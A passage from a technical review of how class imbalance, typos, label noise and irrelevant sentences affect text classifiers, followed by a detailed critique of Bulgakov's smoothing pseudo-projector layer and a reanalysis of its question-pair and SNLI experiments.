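Experiments on image networks confirmed the prediction. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, seven of the classes were common, and the vectors merged completely at a ratio of 5,000 to 1, with one image in each rare class. Another experiment kept five or six images in each rare class and added images to the common ones. At 1,000 to 1, accuracy on the rare classes was worse than with classes of equal size, although the rare classes had lost no data.

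The imbalance ratio at which rare classes merge depends on weight decay. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) reports a ratio above 1,000 for weak weight decay (0.0005) and about 100 for decay ten times as strong. Without weight decay, the classes don't merge at any finite ratio. With a strong enough penalty, they merge at much milder imbalance. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) tested a simplified model with five classes of 500 examples and five of 100, and found that the rare classes merged at a penalty of 0.0033, as its formula predicted.

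Averaging the loss within each class before averaging across classes should prevent merging. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) proves that this restores the regular pattern even on imbalanced data. The result is compatible with the finding that reweighting makes no difference in the end, because that finding assumes a network can bring its loss to zero, and weight decay prevents this.

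Minority collapse needs at least two rare classes, so it can't occur in a two-label classifier such as a spam filter. It could matter for topic classifiers, but the direct tests have used images. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), for example, tested it on imbalanced sets of photographs and handwritten letters.

The closest work on language treats next-token prediction as classification with very uneven class sizes. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small language models on children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. Larger models trained for longer moved closer to some parts of the regular pattern. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, examined 14 pretrained models and found that in all but one, 79 to 91% of the variation in hidden representations was among contexts with the same next token. Abrahao argues that this variation stores information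 about the context and that more training shouldn't remove it.

Neither study covers a classifier fine-tuned on whole passages with a few rare labels. Such a classifier would be easy to test, since the head's weight vectors are available after training. A suitable case would be the paper abstracts that Xiang and colleagues sorted into 67 disciplines. If the angles between the vectors for the rarest disciplines were much smaller than those between the vectors for the common ones, the head would be starting to merge the rare ones. Complete merging seems unlikely, because fine-tuning is usually short and the imbalance in most text collections is far below 1,000 to 1.

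## Typos, bad grammar and other noise unrelated to the label

Shortcuts and chance cues mislead a classifier because they correlate with the label in the training data. Most typos and stray sentences don't correlate with any label, so it isn't obvious that they should do harm. In the experiments so far, they did almost no harm when they appeared in the training texts, but much more when they first appeared in the texts that a finished classifier had to label.

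### Designing a test with added noise

Researchers usually start from a clean dataset and add the noise themselves, so they know exactly what changed. They can add it to the training texts, the test texts or both, and it can affect characters, words or whole sentences. The amount of noise depends on both the share of texts that receive it and the share of each of those texts that changes. If 40% of the texts get typos in 10% of their words, 4% of all the words contain a typo.

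The noise has to be independent of the label, or it becomes a shortcut like the dates that Sekhsaria and colleagues put into one class. The amount of damage also depends on how researchers pick the noise. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how well language models recall facts, puts an irrelevant sentence before each prompt, by default the one that does the most damage to that prompt. Sentences picked at random did less damage but produced the same pattern inside the networks.

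The effect of noise depends on whether it appears in the training data. Suppose every negative review contains "terrible" and no positive review does, but typos turn the word into "terrilbe" in 40% of the negative reviews. A word-counting classifier trained on clean reviews gives no weight to "terrilbe", so it labels those reviews positive. One trained on noisy reviews learns that both spellings indicate a negative review.

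| Training reviews | Accuracy on clean reviews | Accuracy on noisy reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 80% |
| Noisy | 100% | 100% |

The 80% measures how well the classifier copes with noise it has never seen, while the scores in the bottom row measure whether it can learn the task from noisy text. Typos therefore appear to be a serious problem when they are added only at test time, but not when the classifier was trained on the same typos.

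Real typos vary more than this, so a classifier sees each misspelling less often, but training on noisy text can still help. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which such training reduced the damage from corrupted text. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) report in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that it can make a model robust to noise at a chosen scale, such as characters or words.

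### Measuring the effect

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on clean texts minus the accuracy on noisy ones. The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes, so it requires a clean and a noisy version of each text. If noise changes 10 predictions in 100, 5 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the accuracy drop is zero and the flip rate is 10%.

A label can also flip when the text stays the same. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied only the conditions under which they ran. With 32-bit arithmetic, changing the shape of the batch of texts processed together changed no labels. With a 16-bit format, the same change moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from one label to another, and labels flipped mainly where the classifier was nearly undecided. Measuring how often noise flips labels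 therefore requires a control in which the classifier processes the same clean text twice.

Other measures compare the internal workings of a network trained on clean data with those of a network trained on noisy data. Attention divergence compares the weights that a head gives to the same tokens in each network, using the Kullback–Leibler formula Σ a ln(a/ã), where a is the clean network's weight on a token and ã is the noisy network's. If the clean weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the noisy weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. The rank correlation between the two sets of weights is still 1, because the order of the tokens by weight is the same in both.

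Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares hidden representations. Let H be a matrix with one row per test text, holding the clean network's vector for that text after subtracting the average vector, and let H̃ be the same matrix for the noisy network. Then

CKA = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the texts lie relative to each other. If one network places two texts at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and another places them at (0, 1) and (0, −1), each text's two vectors are at right angles, but the CKA is 1 because the second arrangement is the first one rotated.

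### Noise in the training data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses these measures on three language models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the 10,000 training reviews and left the 1,000 test reviews clean. To add typos, they changed a character in about 10% of the words in a corrupted review. To add grammar errors, they swapped pairs such as "is" and "are" or "a" and "an". To add label noise, they flipped a review's label without changing its text.

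| Model | Clean data | Typos in 40% | Grammar errors in 40% | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.33 | 90.91 | 91.41 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 |
| Qwen2 | 94.41 | 94.21 | 94.33 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 |
| Llama-2 | 94.12 | 94.11 | 93.81 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 |

Across both kinds of text noise and all three rates, all 18 sentiment accuracies were within 0.42 points of the clean result. This is strong evidence against the claim that noise by itself harms classifiers, at least for sparse noise in the training text. A correction that filtered out every typo during training could have recovered at most 0.42 points here.

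The researchers also suggest that typos and grammar errors can help a little by acting as mild regularisation. The largest gain on sentiment was 0.39 points, about four reviews in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. On a question-answering task, GPT-2's F1 score rose from 35.51 to 43.97 when 40% of the texts had typos. But when 20% or 30% had typos, it was slightly below the score without typos, so the jump is probably chance variation in one run.

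Flipped labels did far more damage, but they are errors in the labels, not irrelevant content in the text. In principle, a classifier could still make correct decisions after training on many flipped labels. If 40% of labels flip at random, 60% of the reviews of any given kind still have the right label. The loss is then lowest when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.6, so its decision stays correct. A network that memorises individual reviews will do worse.

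GPT-2's accuracy fell to 75.51% when the researchers flipped the labels of reviews they had selected for their influence on the model. With random flips, accuracy was 82.3%, so the selection accounts for nearly 7 of the 16 points lost. If the selected reviews resembled one another, most labels for that kind of review may have been wrong, and the model would have learned the wrong answer for all reviews of that kind.

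Single runs with flipped labels are also unreliable. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 training with 40% of labels flipped on three more random seeds, and the accuracies were 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the last model either learned the opposite of the task or often wrote something that wasn't a label. The typo and grammar results come from single runs too, but 18 results so close to the clean accuracy are hard to explain by luck.

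### Where the networks changed

Flipped labels usually changed attention more than typos or grammar errors did, but even those changes were small. They were largest in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2 and in the early and middle layers of Llama-2. Hidden representations stayed similar in the early layers but diverged in the later ones, where the models hold most of their information about the task. CKA fell to between 0.11 and 0.42 under noise, compared with about 0.89 for pairs of models that learned from clean data with different random seeds. The researchers conclude that noise mainly changes what the feed-forward layers compute and leaves attention fairly stable.

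The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Attention divergence is an average over all heads and tokens, so a large change in one of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 block would look small. In the experiment with actors' names, switching off a few heads removed most of the harm. Later vectors in a residual stream also include every earlier change, so growing divergence doesn't show that the noise acts on the later layers themselves.

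A changed representation does not always mean a worse classifier. In Qwen2 with 40% of labels flipped, final-layer CKA was only 0.612 even on reviews whose predicted label stayed the same, compared with 0.260 on those whose predicted label changed.

In image classifiers, the effect of wrong labels can appear even later in the network. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs after replacing some labels at random, in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. They took each image's nearest neighbour in one representation and checked how near it was in another. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer's representations were almost equivalent whether the labels were clean or noisy, and the information loss appeared in the logits.

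This may not carry over to fine-tuned language models, where CKA fell before the output, and Umar and colleagues did not test text. They note that a wide enough layer with random weights can support almost any classification, so width alone may explain why their hidden layers held up.

### Noise that was already in the data

In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on naturally noisy data to tell complex sentences from simple ones. Every sentence from Wikipedia counted as complex and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, counted as simple, so many labels were wrong. Some sentences were also fragments or leftover markup. Khallaf and Sharoff compared ordinary training with several methods that remove suspicious sentences or soften the labels.

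AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random complex sentence a higher score than a random simple one. For English, AUC rose from 0.52 with ordinary training to 0.92 after filtering. For French, it was already 0.92 with ordinary training and reached 0.94 at best.

The unfiltered English model probably did badly because its training run failed, rather than because of noise. The model trained after removing only 476 of about 363,000 sentences reached 0.92, and it is hard to see how so few sentences could have done so much damage. The English data had 15 complex sentences for every simple one, and a classifier that always answers "complex" has an AUC of 0.5.

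The French data had similar noise but a milder imbalance of 6 to 1, and the model learned normally without a filter. One filter discarded 49% of the French sentences and changed the AUC by less than 0.002, while another discarded a third of them and the AUC fell to 0.54. Repeating the English baseline with several random seeds would show whether noise contributed to its failure.

### Typos that appear only at test time

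Results are very different when models are trained on clean text and tested on noisy text. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,000 clean film-review sentences, then added simulated typos to the test sentences. One model, PIXEL, reads an image of the text instead of tokens.

| Model | Clean | 5% typos | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
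| RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

Some of the drop in accuracy could come from heavy typos that left sentences unreadable and without a clear label. But RoBERTa still classified 86.1% of sentences correctly at the highest typo rate, so most of BERT's extra errors were on sentences whose sentiment could still be determined.

Tokenization probably explains much of the difference between BERT and PIXEL. A misspelled word is usually missing from BERT's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into several pieces. At the highest typo rate, BERT's inputs became 29.8% longer, while the length of PIXEL's hardly changed. Tao and colleagues found that changing one character disturbs the token sequence more than deleting a whole word. In their tests, the performance of very different models declined at nearly the same rate when words were dropped,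 but at different rates when characters changed.

A much simpler classifier can be more robust to noise. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) compares a fine-tuned encoder with a baseline that weighs words by how often they occur, on 195 texts from 12 topics. The encoder scored higher on clean text, 92.8% to 88.2%. After random edits to 15% of the characters, the encoder scored 77.4% and the baseline 87.7%. Even putting the text in capitals lowered the encoder's score by 16 points, while the baseline's didn't change.

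High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness in larger models either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models, without fine-tuning, on requests to a voice assistant. Typos reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5 by 1.3 points. They reduced the accuracy of its predecessor, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, by nearly nine times as much, although Qwen2 was the most accurate model tested. The comparison used 500 requests and one random set of typos.

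### Irrelevant sentences

Adding an irrelevant sentence changes more of the input than a typo does but leaves the original words intact. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The 450 inputs were sentence pairs, some from HANS, and medical notes to sort by urgency. Delaunay appended a neutral sentence to each input and, in a separate test, put typos in 20% of the longer words.

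The typos flipped 6 to 16% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 11.3 points, depending on the model. The irrelevant sentence flipped 2 to 7% of the answers and changed accuracy by −3.3 to +1.3 points. In one version of Qwen3.5, a general language model that Delaunay used for comparison, 33 answers changed but accuracy stayed the same. Repeated requests with identical text gave identical outputs, so the added sentence caused these flips.

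Longer irrelevant passages can make a model much less accurate on a few inputs while barely changing its average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before difficult multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its chance of answering correctly fell by 26.2 points on average.

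Selecting the worst tenth would produce a drop even if the made-up words did nothing, because the model's answers vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimated that drop by resampling answers to the original questions and subtracted it, which left the 26.2 points. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero, so one couldn't tell from the questions alone which were at risk.

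Irrelevant text can also push answers in one direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that models answering yes-or-no questions about images usually said "yes" less often when the prompt included text unrelated to the image. If a text classifier shifted similarly, noise independent of the label would still hurt its accuracy more on one class than the other. Moving the decision threshold could undo a shift that was the same for every input, but not changes that went in both directions.

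## The smoothing pseudo-projector

When a new threshold can't undo a change, the network may need an internal correction. Bulgakov proposed one in March 2026, a small trainable layer that keeps part of each hidden representation and shrinks the rest, in the hope that the rest is mostly noise. The idea comes from multigrid methods, which engineers use to solve very large systems of equations. Bulgakov published on these solvers in the 1990s.

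### Multigrid solvers

To find the temperature at a million points in an engine part, engineers write one equation per point and solve them together as Au = f. The vector u holds the unknown temperatures, and the matrix A describes how each point depends on its neighbours. Solving the system directly takes a lot of computation, so a program usually starts from a guess and improves it.

Suppose the guess is wrong by 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1 degrees at successive points. A simple method that adjusts each point to fit its neighbours soon removes the zigzag and leaves an error of about 2 degrees everywhere. It then makes very little progress, because each point already fits its neighbours.

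Multigrid uses a coarser grid to remove the error that smoothing leaves. *An Introduction to Algebraic Multigrid* (Falgout, 2006) describes the cycle. After a little smoothing, the program calculates the residual f − Au, which measures how far the guess u is from satisfying the equations Au = f. It passes the residual to a grid with fewer points (restriction), solves for the error there, spreads the result back over the fine grid (prolongation) and adds it to the guess. In Falgout's test problem, multigrid took 9 cycles on a grid of 31 by 31 points and 11 on a grid of 961 by 961 points, which has almost a thousand times as many unknowns.

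Xu and Zhang (2020), in *Convergence analysis of inexact two-grid methods*, trace the multigrid idea to Fedorenko in the 1960s and to Brandt, who popularized it in the 1970s. In their formula, the coarse step turns an error e into e − Πe, where Π = Q(QᵀAQ)⁻¹QᵀA, A is the system matrix and Q is the prolongation matrix. Π is a projection onto the vectors that the coarse grid can represent, so the step removes exactly that part of the error.

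If A is the identity matrix, Π becomes Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ, an ordinary projection onto the column space of Q. Bulgakov's layer builds on this matrix. It keeps the coarse part of a hidden representation and shrinks the rest, whereas multigrid subtracts the coarse part of an error.

Much of what makes multigrid work is missing in a text classifier. A solver can calculate a residual to measure how wrong its guess is, but a hidden representation has no equation from which to calculate one. "Smooth" also has a definite meaning in a solver, even in algebraic multigrid, which has no physical grid and where Falgout defines the term through the matrix A. The 768 numbers in a hidden representation have no natural order and no matrix A, as Bulgakov partly acknowledges. In the layer, "smooth" therefore just means "inside whatever subspace training produced".

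### How the layer works

The projector is

P = Q(Q\*Q + εI)⁻¹Q\*

Q\* is a trainable matrix that reduces the 768 numbers of h to c numbers, and Q is a trainable matrix that turns c numbers back into 768. The c-by-c matrix between them ensures that any vector Q can produce comes back almost unchanged. The small constant ε keeps the matrix inversion stable but makes the result slightly inexact.

The layer then replaces h with

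h′ = Ph + α(I − P)h

where α is between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of a projection, h was (2, 1), Ph was (1.76, 1.32) and the remainder was (0.24, −0.32). With α = 0.5, the layer halves the remainder and returns (1.88, 1.16). With α = 1 it does nothing, and with α = 0 it discards the remainder. Applying an exact projector's update n times shrinks the remainder by αⁿ.

Bulgakov combines three projectors with c = 16, 64 and 128 in a weighted average, whose weights are positive, add up to one and change during training. The combination is not a projector, because applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. For example, if the weights are equal and a vector lies in one of the three subspaces, at right angles to the other two, each application multiplies the vector by 1/3. The three subspaces together cover at most 208 of the 768 dimensions. If Q and Q\* are separate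 matrices at each size, the layer adds 319,488 trainable parameters, about 200 times as many as a two-label head has.

A similar operation works along the 128 token positions instead of the 768 dimensions. A trainable matrix defines a 32-dimensional subspace of these positions, and an orthogonal projection replaces each token's vector with a blend of the vectors at other positions. Bulgakov uses an orthogonal projection here because positions do have a natural order.

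In the question-pair tests, the strength of the correction, η = 1 − α, follows a fixed schedule over 30 epochs (passes through the training data): η = 1 − 0.8 × epoch/30. This raises α linearly from about 0, where the layer discards nearly everything outside the kept subspaces, to 0.8. Bulgakov's intuition is that the network should first find the overall shape of the solution and refine the details later.

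The classifier that contains this layer uses Longformer, a transformer for long texts, as its encoder. One more transformer block processes the encoder's output twice, and the result goes through the pseudo-projector. The model then averages the vectors of all tokens and passes the average to a linear head.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the layer treats a hidden representation as h = s + n, where s is the signal and n the noise, and depends on these premises:

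1. The signal lies in the kept subspace, so Ps = s.
2. The noise averages to zero and has nothing to do with the label.
3. Most of the noise lies outside the kept subspace.

The layer then returns s + Pn + α(I − P)n. This leaves the signal intact and multiplies the variance of the noise outside the subspace by α². If the noise spreads evenly over 768 dimensions and the subspace has 128, a sixth of the noise variance lies inside the subspace and is unchanged. With α = 0.5, the total noise variance falls to 37.5% of its original value.

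The algebra is right, but the premises are doubtful for text. An unrelated sentence about the weather moves a hidden representation in a particular direction, and if such sentences appear in only some texts, their effect doesn't average to zero within a text. The first premise isn't guaranteed either, because the subspace is learned by minimizing the classification loss, and whether it contains the signal depends on how well training goes.

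Even when all three premises hold, a linear head gains no information from the layer. Multiplying a coordinate by α shrinks the noise and any evidence in it by the same factor, and a head trained on the result can recover the original score by multiplying its weight on that coordinate by 1/α. In the film-review example, the head's weights were 1.39 for "dull" and 2.94 for "Tuesday". If the layer shrinks the "Tuesday" axis with α = 0.25, raising the weight on that axis to 11.76 restores every prediction. Averaging over tokens doesn't change this, since the average of the shrunken vectors is the shrunken average. If α is above zero and the projector is exact, a linear head can represent the same classifiers with the layer as without it.

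Any gain must therefore come from how training proceeds. With ordinary gradient descent, the gradient for the head's weight on a shrunken coordinate is multiplied by α, and so is the effect of each weight change on the score, so the head learns from that coordinate α² times as fast. At epoch 9 of Bulgakov's schedule, α is 0.24, so learning outside the kept subspace runs at about 6% of normal speed. The slowdown would be smaller with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps. Early in training, the layer works like a lower learning rate for most directions. This could help if those directions contain mainly noise, because a network with many weights and few examples would have less chance to memorise it.

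The projection along token positions has an even smaller role in this model, because the model averages the token vectors straight afterwards. For a text of two tokens and the subspace along (0.8, 0.6), the projection followed by the average gives 0.56 times the first token's vector plus 0.42 times the second's, while the plain average gives 0.5 times each. The two steps together therefore compute a weighted sum of the token vectors, with the same position weights for every text. Such weights can't pick out a question that may appear anywhere among unrelated sentences. They could help by favouring early positions if the average includes the padding that fills up short texts, but leaving padding out of the average would do the same.

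The averaging itself is a weak point. In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, Brothers (2025) finds that when only k vectors in a set matter, the best summary gives each of them a weight of 1/k and the others zero. Plain averaging gives the same result only if there are no irrelevant vectors or if they have the same average as the relevant ones, and it tends to lose more of the signal with each irrelevant vector. Brothers proves that pooling with attention weights can come close to the best summary at any noise level, provided that attention scores clearly separate relevant from irrelevant vectors. The experiments covered images, games and synthetic data but not text. Still, attention can give a sentence a low weight wherever it appears, which the pseudo-projector's fixed matrices can't do.

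### When the projector amplifies noise

The projector is called "pseudo" because the matrices Q and Q\* are trained separately. If Q\* were the transpose of Q, P would be an orthogonal projection (apart from ε) and could never make a vector longer. With separate matrices, the projection is oblique, meaning it moves vectors onto the subspace at a slant.

Let Q = (1, 0)ᵀ and Q\* = (1, 1) in two dimensions, so that the horizontal axis is the signal. Then Q\*Q = 1, and with ε = 0,

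P(x, y) = (x + y, 0)

The pure noise vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), which is identical to a pure signal vector, and once α is 0 no later layer can separate the two. The norm of P, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, is √2, reached for vectors along (1, 1).

The lengthening has no upper limit. For example, with Q\* = (0.1, 1), the vector (0, 1) becomes (10, 0). The constant ε doesn't reliably prevent this. When Q\* is the transpose of Q, Q\*Q can't be negative, so adding ε always makes the inversion possible. But when the matrices are separate, Q\*Q can be −0.1, and adding an ε of 0.1 gives zero, which can't be inverted.

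Bulgakov calls the individual projectors approximately non-expansive and uses transposes in the formula for combining three of them. True transposes would remove this objection, but also the flexibility that Bulgakov gives as the reason for the oblique version. Training might also avoid badly behaved matrices, because they would raise the loss. Measuring the norm of P after training would show directly whether it is expansive.

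### Why it has no reason to drop a shortcut

The projector trains on the same loss as the rest of the network, so it benefits from keeping any shortcut that lowers that loss.

In the film-review example, a one-dimensional subspace can keep everything the classifier uses. If the projector keeps the line along (1.39, 2.94), the head's own weight vector, every score stays the same and the loss remains 0.16. If it could keep only one of the two axes, it would keep "Tuesday", with a loss of 0.20, over "dull", with a loss of 0.50. A 16-dimensional subspace can easily hold both.

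Reducing a representation to fewer dimensions may even favour shortcuts. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the digit. The more reliably it did so, the fewer dimensions the hidden representations effectively used.

They then added a penalty that pushed the representations into still fewer dimensions. In one test the images had two coloured background areas, and the left colour matched the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. With the penalty, accuracy on images where only the right colour was misleading fell from 96.6% to 41.6%. Park and colleagues use the penalty to build a classifier that depends on shortcuts, because its mistakes reveal which training images contradict those shortcuts.

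Their penalty changes the whole encoder, and their networks classified images, so the pseudo-projector may not have the same effect. But in Bulgakov's test on SNLI, a dataset of caption-based sentence pairs, the 16-dimensional projector received the largest of the three weights, so training did favour the narrowest subspace. Bulgakov never adds a shortcut to the data or measures worst-group accuracy. A projection can remove a shortcut if someone chooses which direction to remove, but they must know the cue to do so.

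### A wiggly boundary

Bulgakov's first experiments use synthetic points, not text. A curve with a simple overall shape and small, rapid wiggles separates two classes of points. The network consists of linear layers with a tanh function, each followed by the projector.

With the projector, the learned boundary matched the overall shape of the true boundary better, and validation scores rose faster. Bulgakov gradually enlarged the training set to 8,000 points, about 100 times its original size, and the advantage remained. After 40 epochs, the network without the projector still fitted the overall shape noticeably worse. With two projection steps instead of one, the learned boundary almost coincided with the true one.

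These plots show that the layer can change the course of training, as the learning-speed argument predicts. They are weak evidence about irrelevant content, because no point has an irrelevant part. The wiggles are part of the boundary, so if the labels follow them, a network that smooths them away makes mistakes nearby. The problem also has a simple overall shape, which suits a method that learns such shapes first.

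### Question pairs without added noise

The main text experiments use Quora Question Pairs, in which the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same. Bulgakov sampled 30,000 pairs, removed some to control length and class balance, and used 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. Each input had at most 128 tokens. The comparison is between the same model with and without the projector, on balanced classes, on a 70/30 split and on a 70/30 split with unrelated sentences added. These are approximate averages over all 30 epochs:

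| Test | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Plain | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Balanced | Projector | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 70/30 | Plain | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.56 |
| 70/30 | Projector | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.64 |
| 70/30, added sentences | Plain | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 70/30, added sentences | Projector | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

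The projector has the higher average score in every comparison, but averaging over epochs favors fast learning over good results. People normally use only one version of a trained classifier, usually the last or the best on validation data. A model that scores 0.5 for 15 epochs and 0.8 for the next 15 averages 0.65, which is lower than the average of a model that stays at 0.7 throughout. Bulgakov describes the two training curves on balanced data as visually quite close, and notes that the projector's scores varied more from epoch to epoch.

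The averages for the plain model are also inconsistent with each other. Because of how F1 is calculated, its average over epochs can't exceed the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. The F1 in the table exceeds this limit in the balanced test (0.69 against 0.67), in the 70/30 test (0.56 against at most 0.53) and with added sentences (0.48 against 0.46). At least one figure in each plain row must therefore be slightly wrong, possibly because the averages are rough estimates. The projector's larger leads, such as 0.12 in F1 with added sentences, are too big for this to matter, but its lead of 0.04 in the balanced test is less secure.

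The learning rate, which started at 0.01 and fell to 0.0001, may explain part of the difference. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, fine-tuned a comparable encoder at 0.000025 and the small network on top of it at 0.0001. Bulgakov's higher rates suggest that the Longformer encoder stayed frozen and only the added layers learned, and the rates are high even for those layers. In the runs where Bulgakov reports best epochs, the plain model did best at epochs 26, 30 and 29, near the end of the schedule, when the rate was lowest, as one would expect if the rate had been too high before. The projector slows learning in most directions early on, so a lower learning rate for the plain model might give much of the same benefit, but Bulgakov reports no such comparison.

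### Adding unrelated sentences

In the third test, Bulgakov adds unrelated sentences to the first question of a pair with a probability of 70%. The number of added sentences is between 1 and 10, each equally likely. The sentences come from a fixed list, without repeats within an example. Bulgakov then shuffles the question and the added sentences into random order. The training and evaluation data both get this treatment.

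Bulgakov adds up to ten sentences to a question pair and assumes that its label stays the same. Earlier tests of this kind added much less text. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) appended "and true is true" five times to the premises of MultiNLI test pairs. When people labeled the altered pairs, their label matched the original 85% of the time, which gives some idea of how much padding can obscure a label.

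These are the best epochs for each model on the evaluation data:

| Chosen by | Model | Epoch | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Plain | 26 | 0.648 | 0.450 | 0.778 | 0.570 |
| F1 | Projector | 9 | 0.746 | 0.551 | 0.813 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy | Plain | 30 | 0.761 | 0.638 | 0.472 | 0.542 |
| Accuracy | Projector | 22 | 0.797 | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.639 |

The plain model learned something, though more slowly. At epoch 30 its accuracy was 76.1%, whereas always answering "different" would have scored 70%. Its accuracy peaked in the last epoch, so it may still have been improving when training stopped. Bulgakov instead concludes that the model failed to train. Its averages do suggest failure, since answering "same meaning" to every pair would give an F1 of 0.46.

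Based on the scores, the plain model at its most accurate epoch wrongly accepted 11.5% of the pairs with different meanings and found 47.2% of the pairs with the same meaning. The projector model wrongly accepted 11.9% and found 60.0%. Because it found many more of the true pairs at nearly the same false-alarm rate, its advantage here is not just a different decision threshold. This is the strongest result in Bulgakov's experiments.

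Choosing the best of 30 epochs on the evaluation data makes both models look better than they are. If a model's F1 varied at random by about 2 points from one epoch to the next, the best of 30 epochs would be about 4 points above its typical score. The projector model's scores varied more, so it probably gained more from the selection. Testing the chosen epoch once on a third portion of the data would have avoided the problem. Bulgakov also doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so it isn't clear how much of a 9-point gap could be luck.

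Noise accounts for only part of the projector's lead. On the 70/30 data, the projector was 8 points ahead in average F1 without the added sentences and 12 points ahead with them.

### What fits into 128 tokens

The added sentences may not all fit into the input, which is limited to 128 tokens including both questions. Bulgakov describes the sentences only as semantically unrelated. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, the irrelevant sentences, on topics such as weather and farming, have 8 to 18 words each. Khan and T count roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, so ten sentences of 13 words would take about 170 tokens.

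The way the software shortens the text determines which part the model loses. Suppose each question has 14 tokens. If the software joins the two texts and cuts off the end, the second question is removed entirely whenever the first has seven or more added sentences, which happens in 28% of pairs. If it shortens only the longer text, the original first question is removed in about 7% of pairs. No layer after the cut can recover the missing text, and a classifier that receives only one question of a pair can't determine whether the two mean the same.

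Khan and T measured this loss in Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and reads at most 512 tokens by default. They placed short texts with known labels inside longer documents of irrelevant sentences. When the relevant text lay beyond the limit, accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing (27.0%). The model's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had read the relevant text, so a reader could not detect the loss from the output.

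They also measured distraction separately, with a limit of 2,048 tokens so that nothing was cut off. Accuracy was 79% without added text, 61% with 100 tokens of routine office notices and 52% with 300. Bulgakov's test combines the accuracy lost to distraction with the accuracy lost to cut-off text. The cut affects both models in the same way, so it doesn't explain the projector's lead, but it makes the test a poor measure of how well a network ignores text it has read.

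Using the same list of sentences for training and evaluation also makes the task easier, because a network can learn to recognise those sentences, or their typical vocabulary, without getting better at ignoring irrelevant text in general. Khan and T found such an effect when they fine-tuned Laya on long documents padded with office notices. When the relevant text was visible among new notices of the same kind, accuracy was 27.6 points higher than after fine-tuning on short texts. The gain was 13.2 points when the padding was encyclopedia-like sentences, and accuracy fell by 2.0 points when it was inputs from other classification tasks.

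A fairer test would use different sources of irrelevant text for training and evaluation. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which finds that reasoning models also perform worse when given irrelevant context, uses different sources for its training distractors and its benchmark. Running Bulgakov's comparison that way would show whether the projector helps the network ignore unfamiliar sentences or only recognise familiar ones.

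### SNLI with an 80/20 split

For the next test, Bulgakov used only the entailment and contradiction pairs from SNLI and made one class four times as common as the other. There were 17,174 training pairs and 4,294 evaluation pairs, and no added sentences. The counts of errors in this table follow from the published scores:

| Model | Best epoch | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed positives | False alarms |
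|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29 | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.451 | 0.562 | 477 | 135 |
| Projector | 17 | 0.855 | 0.616 | 0.756 | 0.679 | 212 | 410 |

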